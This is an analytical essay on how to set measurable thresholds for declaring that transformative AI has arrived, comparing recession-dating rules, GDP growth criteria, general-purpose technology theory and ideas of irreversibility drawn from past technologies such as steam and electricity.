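# How to tell when a technological transition has happened: thresholds for transformative AI and earlier technologies

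## What an operational threshold is and what it must do

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that has very large and lasting effects on society, including on the economy, the power of states and international security. The related terms "artificial general intelligence" and "superintelligence" describe what an AI system can do rather than how it changes the world. The *Transformative AI* entry on the Alignment Forum, a site where AI safety researchers publish, makes this distinction.

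The usual definition of transformative AI comes from Holden Karnofsky's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (May 2016), which applied the term to any AI system that sets off a change "comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". Karnofsky was writing for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation now named Coefficient Giving, which planned to make the risks of advanced AI a priority that year. In the agricultural revolution, which began roughly ten thousand years ago, people gave up hunting and gathering for farming. In the industrial revolution, Britain moved to mechanised manufacturing between the mid-eighteenth and mid-nineteenth centuries. Both were transitions in the sense used here, because new technology moved an economy or society from one lasting pattern to another.

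The comparison is useful to a funder asking whether AI could rank among the largest events in history, but much less useful to someone asking whether the event has happened. The definition doesn't specify what to measure. A later note from Open Philanthropy charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being to convey the intended size of change, while *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) plotted world economic output beside war-making capacity, and these measures need not move together. The definition also doesn't specify how large the change must be, since "comparable" could mean half as large or nine-tenths as large. It doesn't specify where the change must happen, although Britain industrialised generations before most of the world. It also sets no period, so a change that took two centuries might count as readily as one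 that took ten years.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone compared four published definitions of transformative AI, found all four ambiguous, and went on to propose three levels of transformation. In Open Philanthropy's experience, most people who encounter its definition misunderstand it, partly because "fourth industrial revolution" usually refers to something far smaller. Karnofsky acknowledged in the original 2016 post that the headline definition "leaves a great deal of room for judgment", and described the post's list of qualifying abilities as "far from precise" too.

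### Definitions in words and operational criteria

Economists have defined recessions both in words and by an operational criterion. The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private American research organisation, keeps the standard list of US recessions. Its *Business Cycle Dating Procedure* defines a recession in words, as a significant fall in economic activity that spreads across the economy and lasts more than a few months. The financial press often prefers an operational criterion, that real gross domestic product (GDP) has fallen for two quarters in a row. This criterion has a measure (real GDP), a value (growth below zero), a period (two successive quarters) and a data source (the national accounts), so two people with the same figures have to agree on whether there is a recession. The threshold is the value at which the event counts as having happened.

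The two approaches sometimes disagree. In 2001 the committee identified a recession although output did not fall in two consecutive quarters. The committee objects that two trivially small declines would count as a recession under the rule, that the rule leaves out employment and income, and that it cannot be used to date a recession to a particular month.

For AI, Karnofsky's sentence is the definition in words. *Will the world economy grow by more than 30%*, a question on the prediction market Manifold, has an operational criterion. It resolves yes if, before 2035, world output in any single year exceeds 130% of the highest total for any earlier year. Comparing output with the highest earlier year excludes recoveries. If output fell by 20% in a disaster and then rose by 30%, it would be only 4% above its old peak, and the answer would still be no. However, the criterion does not mention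 AI, so a yes would show that growth had exploded but not what caused it.

### Output, productivity and diffusion

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the total value of the finished goods and services that a country produces in a year. Real GDP is GDP adjusted for inflation. World output, also called gross world product, is the sum of all countries' GDP.

Growth compounds, which makes percentages hard to picture, and a doubling time is often easier. If output grows at a rate *g* each year, then after *T* years it has multiplied by (1 + *g*)^*T*. Setting this equal to 2 and taking logarithms gives

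*T* = ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*)

At 3% growth, output doubles in about 23 years. At 30% it doubles in about 2.6 years, and over the 23 years that an economy growing at 3% needs for one doubling, it would multiply more than 400 times. Between these lies a figure of 10% growth in world GDP, which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists among economic definitions of artificial general intelligence. It implies a doubling about every seven years. (Another definition on METR's list is $100 billion in profits, a sum that a single successful company could earn without any visible change in world growth.)

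Output can grow because people work more or because each hour of work yields more. RAND, a US research institute, divides growth in output per hour into three parts: improvements in the quality of labour, such as better education; capital deepening, meaning more equipment per worker; and the remainder, which is growth in total factor productivity (TFP). If output per hour grows by 2% in a year, and better-trained workers account for 0.3 percentage points and extra machinery for 0.9, TFP growth is the remaining 0.8 points. Economists read TFP growth as a sign of better technology and organisation, but because it is a remainder, it also includes any errors in measuring the other quantities.

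Diffusion is the spread of a technology among its possible users, often slow at first, then fast, then slow again as few non-users remain. Surveys are the usual way to track it. Coyle and Poquiz (2025), in *Making AI Count*, compare two British business surveys, from 2023 and 2024. Both found about a fifth of firms using or testing AI, but the share answering that AI did not apply to them was 60% in the first survey and 51% in the second. If those firms are not possible users, AI has spread to considerably more than a fifth of possible users.

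### Who needs a threshold

Forecasters need an operational threshold because somebody eventually has to declare the answer to their questions. The economist Bryan Caplan has bet that world output will not exceed 130% of its previous peak in any year by January 1, 2043, a wager listed in Metaculus' *Forecast 2025 With Future Perfect*. With terms like these, neither side can argue afterwards about what "transformed" meant. The choice of terms also changes the forecast. In October 2025 the median answer to Metaculus' *In which year will the world's real GDP first exceed 130%* (2020) was January 2055, while the median on the same site for the arrival of "transformative AI" was May 2042. The gap of more than twelve years suggests that many forecasters see these as separate events, although the comparison is imperfect because different people answered the two questions (114 and 163 respectively).

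Economists can sometimes do without a threshold by assuming that transformative AI already exists and working out what would follow. The organisers of a September 2025 conference asked participants to do this, according to Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek's *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*. Checking such work against real events, however, requires a measurable threshold. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) sets the threshold at total factor productivity (TFP) growth of at least three to five times its historical average. This is much closer to an operational criterion than "comparable to the industrial revolution", though applying it still requires choosing the country and the years used to calculate the average.

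Governments already tie money to thresholds. Under a US programme, a state must pay an extra thirteen weeks of unemployment benefit when its insured unemployment rate meets two conditions, according to the Hawaii Department of Labor. The rate, roughly the share of covered workers claiming regular benefits, must average at least 5% over thirteen weeks and be at least 120% of its average for the same weeks of the two previous years. Anthropic (2026) has proposed a similar framework for AI, which attaches sets of policies to US unemployment of about 5%, about 10%, and above any historical peak. Anthropic chose unemployment because people understand it and statisticians publish it regularly.

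*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) recommends watching a set of indicators instead of relying on automatic triggers. It argues that capability thresholds are hard to specify in advance and that people dispute their significance once they are reached. US export controls offer some support for this concern. According to *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a review of terminology, the controls in the 1990s defined a "high-performance computer" as one capable of 195 million theoretical operations per second, and chips improved so quickly that officials had to update the figure six times within a decade.

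The worry is a good reason not to base policy on a single number, but numbers are still needed. People who watch indicators without agreeing on threshold values only postpone the argument until more is at stake. The recession committee takes a middle approach. It applies no fixed formula, and it has not changed any date it has announced since its creation in 1978. But economists have had dozens of US recessions to practise on, and transitions on the scale of the industrial revolution are far rarer.

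### Three dates

People who disagree about whether a technology has "arrived" are often dating different events. Engineers built the first electronic computers in the 1940s. By 1987 computers were common enough that the economist Robert Solow remarked that one could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics. US productivity growth averaged more than 2.8% a year in the decade ending in 2005 (Brynjolfsson, Benzell and Rock, 2020). The computer's invention, spread and statistical effect span about half a century, and a person could defend any of the three as the date of the computer revolution.

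The last date can also be less final than it looks. US productivity growth fell by half after 2005. Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculate that US GDP would have been about $4.2 trillion higher at the end of 2019 if productivity had kept growing at its 1995–2004 pace. Economists who required only a few years of faster growth would have dated a computer revolution to the late 1990s, but they might have found no revolution if they had required a lasting rise.

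Part of the delay is in the economy, because firms take time to reorganise around a new tool, and part is in the statistics. Coyle and Poquiz expect official figures to show an AI transformation only with long lags, since statisticians must first revise their classifications, surveys and even concepts. They give steam as an example. Tables of what industries buy and sell, had anyone compiled them at the time, would have shown more steam engines and more cotton, but not the change in how people worked. A count of new factories and of textile workers living in towns would have shown that change sooner.

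Open Philanthropy suggests that the eventual impact of the industrial revolution may have been almost guaranteed by 1810, when most of it was still to come. No statistical series directly shows when a future impact becomes almost guaranteed.

### Five tests

*Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* cites Jonas Schuett's list of requirements for legal definitions, which should cover neither too much nor too little and be precise, understandable, practicable and flexible. A criterion for a historical transition must meet most of these requirements and also account for time. Five questions show how candidate criteria differ.

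An operational threshold must be measurable with data that exist. The British statistics office asks firms about AI adoption in a survey that runs only every three years, and official classifications are too coarse to separate AI from other software. A criterion that depends on figures nobody collects can't be applied until someone runs a new survey.

An operational threshold must date the transition to within a few years. Historians' dates are usually much looser. One list of technological transformations that Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone reproduce dates the shift to large-scale use of coal to 1770–1800, and the age of steel, motors and telephones to 1860–1900. Windows of thirty or forty years are precise enough for historians but too wide to settle a question with a deadline of 2035.

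A threshold should be able to detect past transitions without false alarms. Applying a criterion to old data to check this is called a back-test, and the two-quarter rule fails one in 2001. Both false alarms and missed transitions can do harm. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts* observes that overreaction could misallocate resources, while too little preparation could leave workers without support. A very high threshold avoids false alarms but can miss real transitions. World output has never grown by 30% in a year, so a threshold set there would have missed the industrial revolution. A rule can also miss a transition if its baseline rises along with growth. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), which compares the thresholds that AI companies have set for AI-driven acceleration of AI research, warns that the trend used for comparison should come from a fixed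 period. For example, if growth ran at 2%, 3%, 4.5%, 6.75% and 10.1% in successive years, it would have risen fivefold, but a rule that requires growth to double from one year to the next would never have been triggered. Back-tests are also limited by a shortage of cases, since Karnofsky counts only two events of the relevant size in about ten thousand years.

A threshold can confirm a transition too late to be useful. The recession committee has announced turning points between 4 and 21 months after they occurred, partly because it waits for the agencies to revise their data. The average delay for the start of a recession is about seven months. In June 2020 the committee announced that a recession had begun in February, and it later determined that the economy had reached its low point in April, before the announcement. Recognising a recession late does limited harm to a forecaster, but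 a similar delay is worse for a government that means to act during a transition. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* warns that people may be able to judge whether AI is "transformative" only in retrospect, after it has spread through the economy.

An operational threshold must measure what people care about. The rule for extended unemployment benefits is precise but fails this test. Russell Sage Foundation's *Why Extended UI Benefits Turned Off Early in 33 States* describes how the extra payments stopped while long-term unemployment remained high. The rule uses the insured unemployment rate, which covers only people in the regular programme, so workers who exhaust their regular benefits drop out of the count without having found a job. Output also misses things people care about. By Coyle and Poquiz's figures, OpenAI had about 15.5 million subscribers to its standard paid service and an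 estimated 400 million weekly users in May 2025, but the national accounts do not record as household consumption what the free users gained. A catastrophe caused by AI would lower output, even though it would change the world more than most booms. In *Comments on GWP Growth*, a review of a paper on the prospects for very fast growth, Korinek asked "growth in what?" and pointed out that economists had defined GDP from a human point of view.

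## How economic historians define general-purpose technologies

Economists call inventions as far-reaching as steam power and electricity general-purpose technologies, meaning technologies that most of the economy uses, that keep improving and that make many further inventions possible. This category might provide a threshold for transformative AI. If historians can say when electricity became a general-purpose technology, perhaps they can say when AI does, and that date could stand in for a change "comparable to" the industrial revolution. For this to work, it must be clear which technologies qualify and when they first did, and those that qualify must also have large effects on the economy.

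### Three characteristics

Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1992) introduced the term in *General Purpose Technologies "Engines of Growth?"* and suggested that a few key technologies drive whole eras of growth. They attributed three characteristics to these technologies. Pervasiveness means many industries use the technology as an input. Mines, mills and ships, for example, all used steam engines. Improvement means the technology has a lot of room to get better, as computers did. Innovational complementarity, which later authors call innovation spawning, means progress in the technology makes research more productive in the industries that use it. When electric motors became practical, for example, it became worthwhile for manufacturers to redesign their factories.

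These characteristics reinforce one another. A better motor makes it more profitable to redesign factories, the owners of the redesigned factories buy more motors, and the larger market gives motor makers a reason to improve the motor again. Bresnahan and Trajtenberg showed that this process can run too slowly. If makers and users deal with each other only through arm's-length market transactions, both will innovate "too little, too late", and they will be slowed further because each has difficulty predicting the other's progress. So a long delay between invention and widespread use is roughly what one would expect from the theory.

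The definition of a general-purpose technology sets no minimum for any of the characteristics it lists and gives no rule for combining them. In *General Purpose Technologies*, Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005) concede that "most technologies possess each of these characteristics to some degree", so general-purpose technologies differ from others only in degree. They compared the spread of electricity and information technology in the United States and found that electricity was more pervasive, since manufacturing industries adopted it at much the same time. Information technology improved faster, with prices falling at least 100 times as fast as the price of electricity had, and patents and trademarks rose more sharply as it spread. Which of the two counts as more "general-purpose" therefore depends on which characteristic one cares about.

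### Six characteristics

Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey, in *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, use a longer list. They play down productivity and add a requirement that nothing else can do the same job. The table shows their six characteristics with one of their less obvious examples, the three-masted sailing ship that opened up ocean trade.

| Characteristic | Meaning | The three-masted ship |
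|---|---|---|
| Supporting technologies | The technology develops together with others that make it up or support it | Sails, rigging and hulls improved alongside navigation and timekeeping |
| Enabled technologies | It makes possible many inventions that are not part of it | Joint-stock companies, new kinds of port and warehouse |
| Transformative consequences | Some of what it enables changes the economy, society and politics | European colonialism, and a shift of trade from the Mediterranean to the Atlantic |
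| No close substitutes | Nothing else can do its main jobs | No alternative for crossing oceans until the iron steamship |
| Wide application | It has many uses, or one use that most of the economy needs | Freight, passengers, war, messages, exploration |
| Crude beginnings | It starts out limited and develops over time | It grew out of vessels such as the fifteenth-century Portuguese caravel |

Electricity meets the six requirements more easily. Its supporting technologies included the dynamo, the alternator, the transformer and the transmission line, and cheap generation gave people a reason to build networks. The technologies it enabled changed the factory. A steam-powered factory ran its machines from a central drive shaft, so the machines that needed the most power had to stand closest to it. Once each machine had its own electric motor, managers could arrange machines in the order the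 work passed through them. This change, together with tools that could cut hardened steel, helped make Henry Ford's assembly line possible. The assembly line had social consequences too, because it mass-produced the family car, which helped to create the suburb.

Bekar and colleagues test for substitutes by imagining that electricity is removed altogether and people have to use the next best alternative. Semaphore and a fast postal service could imperfectly replace the telephone, but nothing could replace the internet. Any city-wide power cut shows how widely electricity is used. Electricity also began as a crude technology. People had been investigating electricity and magnetism for at least 200 years before the telegraph, and early generators powered little more than lighting, small motors and streetcars.

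This is a persuasive account of why electricity mattered, but it would have been much less useful as a test at the time. New York's first large power station opened in 1882 and Ford produced the first Model T in 1908, so on this evidence an observer would have waited at least a quarter of a century to confirm the transformative consequences. Measurement is also a problem. Bekar and colleagues suggest using the number of technologies that would disappear along with electricity as a proxy for how general it has become, but as far as they know nobody has collected quantitative data on the six characteristics. For now, applying the list takes extensive historical research and a good deal of judgement.

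### Defining by characteristics or by effects

Economic historians disagree mainly over whether the definition should include economic effects. The published version of Jovanovic and Rousseau's *General purpose technologies* (2005) reserves the term for new ways of producing and inventing things that have a "protracted aggregate impact". An aggregate impact shows up in figures for the whole economy, such as productivity growth. Bekar and colleagues leave such effects out of their definition because they want to find out when general-purpose technologies have them.

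Their best example is the laser. Astronomers, shops and hospitals all use lasers, which have made many new things possible, so lasers meet all six criteria. Yet they have not disrupted the wider economy as most new general-purpose technologies have. Bekar and colleagues think this is because lasers fitted into the existing economy. A shop can add a laser scanner to its checkout and carry on much as before, whereas a factory owner who wanted the full benefit of electric motors had to rearrange the building.

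Lasers make it hard to use general-purpose technology as a threshold, because they have all six characteristics but not the economic effects. If the definition requires those effects, lasers don't qualify, and every general-purpose technology has necessarily changed the economy. Observers would then have to wait for the effects to appear in economic data before applying the label, so the label would give them no new information. If the definition leaves effects out, observers could classify AI quite early, but they could no longer infer that the economy was going to change much. A committee using the six characteristics as its threshold would have declared a laser revolution. Karnofsky defines transformative AI by its effects, so a technology can have all six characteristics and still fall far short of that definition.

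Some theorists hoped to identify general-purpose technologies by a pattern in economic growth, with a slowdown while firms adjust and a surge afterwards. Bekar and colleagues trace this prediction to the convenient assumptions of early models, namely that only one general-purpose technology existed at a time, and that everybody recognised it on arrival and could foresee its value over its whole life. They argue that more recent models, which drop some of these assumptions, do not imply that either a slowdown or a surge must happen. Jovanovic and Rousseau are more confident in the pattern because they found slow productivity growth early in both the electricity and the computer eras, though two eras in one country are limited evidence for a general rule.

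### Whether a technology arrives on a date

Bekar and colleagues accept that their definition does not give a date when a technology becomes general-purpose. They write that the electronic computer clearly was not a general-purpose technology in 1950 and clearly was one by 1990, but that the change is a continuous process with "no clear point in time" at which it happens.

The arrival of electricity is also hard to date. Jovanovic and Rousseau choose 1894, when the hydroelectric plant at Niagara Falls started up, but they point out that Edison had invented his light bulb in 1879 and that a power station was running in New York by 1882. For information technology they choose 1971, when Intel's first microprocessor appeared, although a mainframe had been used to predict the winner of the 1952 presidential election. They justify both dates by when adoption reached one per cent in the median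 industry, so the precision comes from adoption data and not from the definition of a general-purpose technology. End dates are disputed as well. Jovanovic and Rousseau end the electrification era in about 1930, when adoption levelled off. Bekar and colleagues object that many later technologies would have been impossible without electricity, and that it will remain a general-purpose technology for a long time.

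Historians do not agree on which steam engine to use when dating the technology. Nuvolari, in *Understanding successive industrial revolutions*, separates the low-pressure engines of Newcomen and Watt from the high-pressure engines of the start of the nineteenth century. The two kinds looked much alike, but engineers needed different knowledge to build the later one, and many of them resisted using high-pressure steam. Other scholars have argued that only the Corliss engine, a later American design, qualifies as a general-purpose technology. If all of these engines count as one technology, its life cycle lasted more than a hundred years. Otherwise, historians have to decide which improvements were large enough to start a new technology, and Nuvolari notes that this work remains largely undone.

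### Field's objections

The economic historian Alexander Field argued in 2011 that the category may obscure more than it clarifies. Bekar and colleagues quote his objections at length and try to answer them.

Field doubts whether the histories of steam, electricity and computing have enough in common to justify putting them in one category. *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies* gives this objection some support, observing that research has concentrated on what these technologies share, although each brings a distinct benefit (steam provided power, while the internet made communication easier). Bekar and colleagues reply that every abstraction suppresses differences. Economists find it useful to distinguish monopolies, oligopolies and competitive industries, even though no sharp line separates an industry with *n* firms from one with *n* + 1. This is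 a fair defence of the concept as a tool for theory, but someone who has to say whether a technology has crossed a threshold needs a clearer boundary.

Field also thinks that economists credit the wrong inventions. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attributed the acceleration of American manufacturing productivity after the First World War to a new kind of factory built around the electric dynamo. According to Field, engineers had been developing the dynamo for decades, and the critical innovation for commercial electric power was the steam turbine. Bekar and colleagues partly agree, admitting that their own earlier book appears to put too much weight on the practical dynamo of 1867. They define electricity as the whole body of knowledge about how to generate and distribute current, which grew over a long period through many inventions,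 rather than as any single machine. This answers Field, but it also means that historians can't use any one invention to date electricity's arrival.

The most important objection for detecting transitions is that single-purpose inventions may also have large effects. Field points out that the cotton gin, which separates cotton fibre from seed, did one job and arguably had large effects on productivity, whereas the felt-tipped pen is general-purpose and trivial. Bekar and colleagues exclude the pen because it has many close substitutes. They accept the point about the cotton gin, agreeing that their theory allows other inventions to have some of the same effects. Anyone who watched only for general-purpose technologies could therefore miss a transition caused by narrower inventions.

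The substitutes test is less firm than the example of the pen makes it look. In *Economic Transformations*, a review of that earlier book, Mokyr (2006) asks why ships are on the list of general-purpose technologies and screws are not, when almost any mechanical device needs screws. Bekar and colleagues answer that screws have close enough substitutes in each of their uses. But water wheels could do much of the work of early steam engines, and few people would take steam off the list for that reason. Mokyr also complains more generally that a general-purpose technology has to complement "a lot" of other techniques, and readers must decide how many that is.

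It is also hard to show that a technology is not general-purpose. Bekar and colleagues argue that finding all six characteristics proves a technology is general-purpose, but that failing to find them usually proves nothing, because further research might uncover them. They use this argument to reject a patent study in which electricity did not qualify. The logic may be sound, but a criterion must be able to rule technologies out if historians are to use it in practice.

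### How many revolutions, and when

Because so much is left to judgement, the lists vary widely. The shortest has only two or three entries since the industrial revolution: steam, electricity and, more doubtfully, information and communications technology. *Economic Transformations* (2005), the book by Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar that Mokyr reviewed, has the longest well-known list, with two dozen entries since the beginning of farming. They include writing, bronze, printing, the factory system, the airplane and lean production (a way of organising factories that Japanese carmakers developed).

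Some of this variation is deliberate. Bekar and colleagues offer two definitions that differ by a few words. The narrower one requires a technology to have many uses across most of the economy, while the broader one requires only that most of the economy use it, even for a single purpose, and so includes the railway. They prefer the broader definition because they want to study how general-purpose technologies interact and replace one another, which they couldn't do with a list of one technology per era.

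David and Wright worried that "the concept may be getting out of hand" and suggested that some entries might be parts of deeper breakthroughs. Their worry is well founded for a back-test, because fourteen of the two dozen entries date from after about 1750, or roughly one every twenty years. Only one of Karnofsky's two transitions, the industrial revolution, falls in that period, so if each new general-purpose technology counted as a sign of a transition, nearly all the signs would be false positives. The same criterion might also miss the industrial revolution. By Mokyr's account, *Economic Transformations* denies that general-purpose technologies drove it and treats steam, the only one the book associates with the years 1760–1830, as a relatively minor factor.

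Carlota Perez, who studies technological change, gives a single date for each revolution, which these lists do not. Stratechery, a technology newsletter, lists the launching events in her scheme as the opening of Arkwright's cotton mill at Cromford in 1771, the test of the *Rocket* locomotive for the Liverpool–Manchester railway in 1829, the opening of Carnegie's steel plant in Pittsburgh in 1875, the first Ford Model T in 1908 and the announcement of Intel's microprocessor in 1971.

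These dates are good evidence of when somebody first showed that a thing could be done, or done cheaply, but poor evidence of when an economy changed. One mill at Cromford made little difference to British output in 1771, and Perez does not claim otherwise. Nuvolari explains that Perez's "great surges of development" are periods in which production is reorganised around a new set of technologies, with an installation phase followed by a deployment phase, and are not meant to match phases in the economic statistics.

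The launching events also depend on hindsight, because nobody can know in the year of a demonstration whether the invention will become as widely used as the microprocessor. Many inventions have had an impressive first demonstration but did not lead to a revolution. Bekar and colleagues mention hydrogen fuel cells, which have many of the characteristics needed to become a general-purpose technology, but which engineers have not yet made efficient enough for wide use.

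Perez chooses 1971 for computing, as do Jovanovic and Rousseau, and the one-percent adoption rule gives the same year, so that date is better supported than most. The dates for electricity differ, because Perez places it in an age that began with a steel plant in 1875, nineteen years before the Niagara Falls power plant. Economic historians also disagree about how many revolutions there were. *Technological Revolutions* (Perez and Murray Leach, 2022) surveys the debate over which ones to count. Nuvolari would rather return to the traditional three industrial revolutions, because technologies such as steam spread too slowly to fit into waves of about fifty years.

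### Whether AI belongs in the class

In *What Is AI's Place in History?* (2024), Perez treats AI as a key development within the information and communications revolution that began with the microprocessor, not as the start of a new revolution, because AI depends on the internet, which depends on powerful chips and computers. Perez speculates that the next revolution might combine AI with biotechnology and new materials. But dependence seems a weak reason not to count a technology separately, since computers depend on electricity and most lists include both.

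Vannuccini and Prytkova (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence's New Clothes?*, made the most detailed case against AI as a general-purpose technology, taking the usual criteria one at a time. On pervasiveness, they found that AI had many uses but that few industries used it heavily. In a large US government survey covering 2017, only 2.8% of firms were using or testing machine learning, and in 2019 AI jobs made up no more than 2.4% of job postings in any sector. On improvement, they argued that progress came in bursts and depended on joint advances in algorithms, chips and data. On uniqueness, they thought that older software or human workers could still do most of what AI did. They also argued that AI takes part in research itself, in addition to making other people's research more productive. They concluded that AI is better described as a "large technical system", infrastructure comparable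 to the internet.

The figures predate the current generation of AI models. In the British surveys that Coyle and Poquiz compared, about a fifth of firms were using or testing AI by 2023–24. Vannuccini and Prytkova called AI adoption "a moving frontier" and said that the general-purpose label was still premature. Their standard may also have been too strict. By Nuvolari's figures, mining, textiles and metal manufacturing accounted for about 88% of the steam power in British industry in 1870. A standard that disqualifies AI for being concentrated in a few industries would also disqualify steam at that date, when Britain had been industrialising for a century.

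The argument about systems has held up better, but it only counts against definitions that treat a general-purpose technology as a single, stand-alone component. Bekar and colleagues don't define it that way. They treat electricity as a bundle of generators, transformers and transmission lines that improved together. Similarly, a technology that takes part in research fits Jovanovic and Rousseau's phrase about a new method of "producing and inventing". Uniqueness is the criterion on which Vannuccini and Prytkova's doubts still carry weight, though whether AI meets it can change as AI systems take on work that neither older software nor people can do as well.

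More recent authors are readier to call AI a general-purpose technology, though they don't draw dramatic conclusions from this. In *A New Industrial Revolution?*, Kishtainy (2025) thinks that AI may be a distinct general-purpose technology with the potential of steam or electricity, and expects its full effect to take time, as theirs did. In *MAMLM as a General Purpose Technology*, DeLong (2025) expects productivity gains to come through many small changes that add up, "not with a bang". If they are right, AI could meet every definition of a general-purpose technology without the transition having an identifiable date.

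In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) ask whether generative AI's economic effects will resemble those of the light bulb or the dynamo. The light bulb raised output per hour as it spread. Once everyone had light bulbs, output per hour stayed higher but the extra growth stopped. General-purpose technologies such as the dynamo affect growth for longer because they keep prompting further innovations. If a technology like the light bulb raises output per hour by 10% as it spreads over ten years, it adds almost one percentage point a year to growth for that decade and nothing afterward. A dynamo could add the same amount in its first ten years, so an economist with only those ten years of data could not tell which of the two had arrived.

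## Irreversible change and the point of no return

The dynamo kept changing the economy long after the light bulb had stopped doing so. Some writers think this kind of permanence makes a change a transformation. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone reviewed past technologies that people call transformative and concluded that all of them changed the course of human life in practically irreversible ways, meaning that no motivated group could undo the change with the will, knowledge and resources available.

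Transformations also differ in breadth (how many aspects of life they affect) and extremity (how large the change is for its time). Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone use breadth and extremity to separate three levels of AI.

| Level | Change the AI could bring about | Historical analogue | Possible AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | Practically irreversible, mainly in one domain such as warfare or education | Nuclear weapons | Drone swarms, mass surveillance |
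| Transformative | Practically irreversible, and broad enough to affect most important aspects of life | Electricity, the internal combustion engine | Much better language models |
| Radically transformative | Also extreme enough to change measures of human progress radically, or to reverse trends that people thought irreversible | The agricultural and industrial revolutions | AI that can do most economically relevant tasks |

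Karnofsky's "transformative AI" belongs on the bottom row of the table, so two people who disagree about whether it has arrived may have different rows in mind. The levels also don't have to occur in order. Nuclear weapons did not lead to any broader transformation, and Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone think radical change could arrive without a milder change first. An observer therefore can't rely on changes in the upper rows as early warnings of the bottom one.

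### What makes a change irreversible

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone use the definition of "irreversible" from Verbruggen (2013), *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making*. An irreversible change has long-lasting effects, is impossible or extremely costly to undo, and creates, destroys or impairs something that has no functional equivalent.

Electricity meets all of these conditions. People have depended on it for more than a century, and trying to eliminate it would probably cause catastrophic loss of life by disrupting healthcare and trade. Bekar and colleagues applied a similar test for substitutes and found that many of electricity's uses have none.

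Nuclear weapons meet the conditions in a different way. Daily life doesn't depend on them, and a government can dismantle its arsenal, as South Africa's did. But governments can't erase the knowledge of how to build the weapons, and that knowledge changed how great powers weigh the risks of war.

Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone connect irreversibility with lock-in, which happens when so many people use a technology for some purpose that it becomes extremely difficult to switch. The economist Brian Arthur explained in 1989 how lock-in can arise when each new user makes a technology more attractive to the next. Suppose that people choose one at a time between technologies A and B. Half get 10 units more value from A and half get 10 units more from B, but everyone also gains one unit for each person already using the same technology. At first people choose the one they prefer. But if A happens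 to get 11 users ahead, everyone from then on will choose A, even those who prefer B. If different people had chosen first, B might have been locked in instead.

In 1985, Paul David used the QWERTY keyboard, which dates from an 1878 typewriter patent, as an example of a choice that is hard to reverse. Typists learned QWERTY because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought those machines because typists knew the layout. Many people now think the layout is poor, but it is very unlikely to change.

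Irreversibility alone can't identify a transformation. The QWERTY keyboard layout has lasted well over a century, and replacing it would mean retraining most of the world's typists, yet hardly anyone would consider it as transformative as electricity. A further requirement that nothing else could serve the same function might exclude the keyboard, since other layouts do the same job. But it wouldn't exclude the extinction of an obscure beetle, which is permanent and may destroy something with no equivalent, yet doesn't transform society. Transformations therefore have to be identified mainly by their breadth and extremity, and Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone give no minimum value for either.

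Verbruggen treats reversibility as a matter of degree and suggests that, for a given degree of substitutability, the cost of undoing an action measures how revocable it is. In principle, this could give a working criterion, such as counting a change as irreversible once undoing it would cost more than a year's output. When New York's first large power station opened in 1882, abandoning electricity would have inconvenienced a small number of customers. Today it would be a disaster, so the cost must have crossed the threshold since then. But economists can't observe the cost of undoing a change if nobody tries to undo it. They would have to imagine a modern economy without electricity and estimate the difference in output, and their dates for when the threshold was crossed could easily be decades apart.

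### Too late or too early

Under Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's definition, observers can call a change practically irreversible only after it is complete. Even then, the judgment is provisional, because new tools might make the change reversible. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone suggest, for example, that radically transformative AI might undo inequalities left by colonialism, which many people have regarded as permanent.

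The word "potential" creates the opposite difficulty. All three levels cover AI with the potential to cause irreversible change, because nobody can be certain in advance what a type of system will do. A system could therefore qualify while still in a laboratory, before it had affected any statistics. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone thought that the AI of their time might be enough for a narrow transformation if governments used it widely for surveillance, though they thought this depended more on politics than on technology. Claims about potential are also hard to disprove, because supporters of a technology that never transforms anything can still argue that it could have.

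Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies AI scenarios, defines transformative AI as AI that "causes significant, irreversible changes broad enough to impact all of society". The definition requires actual changes, so people can apply it only in retrospect. If a company released a system in 2030 and it had irreversibly changed society by 2045, the system would have been transformative from the start, but nobody could have been sure of that until 2045. Convergence Analysis distinguishes the date when someone develops transformative AI from the date when it transforms society, but thinks the gap may be short.

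Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* estimates a similar "diffusion gap", the time between AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that actually does half of them. It gives a 25% chance that the gap is less than three years and a 50% chance that it is less than ten. These are one person's guesses, but if they are about right, there is an even chance that a definition by potential and a definition by effects would give dates ten or more years apart.

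### How long a change must last

*Long-Term Economic Growth and the History of Technology* (Mokyr 2005, quoted by Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone) calls the industrial revolution a "phase transition", after which "the old parameters no longer hold". The term comes from physics, where it describes changes such as water freezing. In economic history, the relationships between quantities change. Before industrialisation, a rise in output usually led to a larger population, which used up the gain and brought living standards back down. *Culture and the Great Escape* describes how England, and then other parts of north-western Europe, escaped this pattern through "a permanent uncoupling of living standards from population growth rates".

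Different transitions may break different relationships. *Explaining the industrial transition* (2008) identifies two phase transitions in world economic history, the domestication of plants and animals and the invention of engines that turn heat into mechanical work. Both enlarged the economy, but only the industrial revolution brought more than two centuries of sustained growth in income per head. Someone who looked only for such growth could have missed the beginning of farming.

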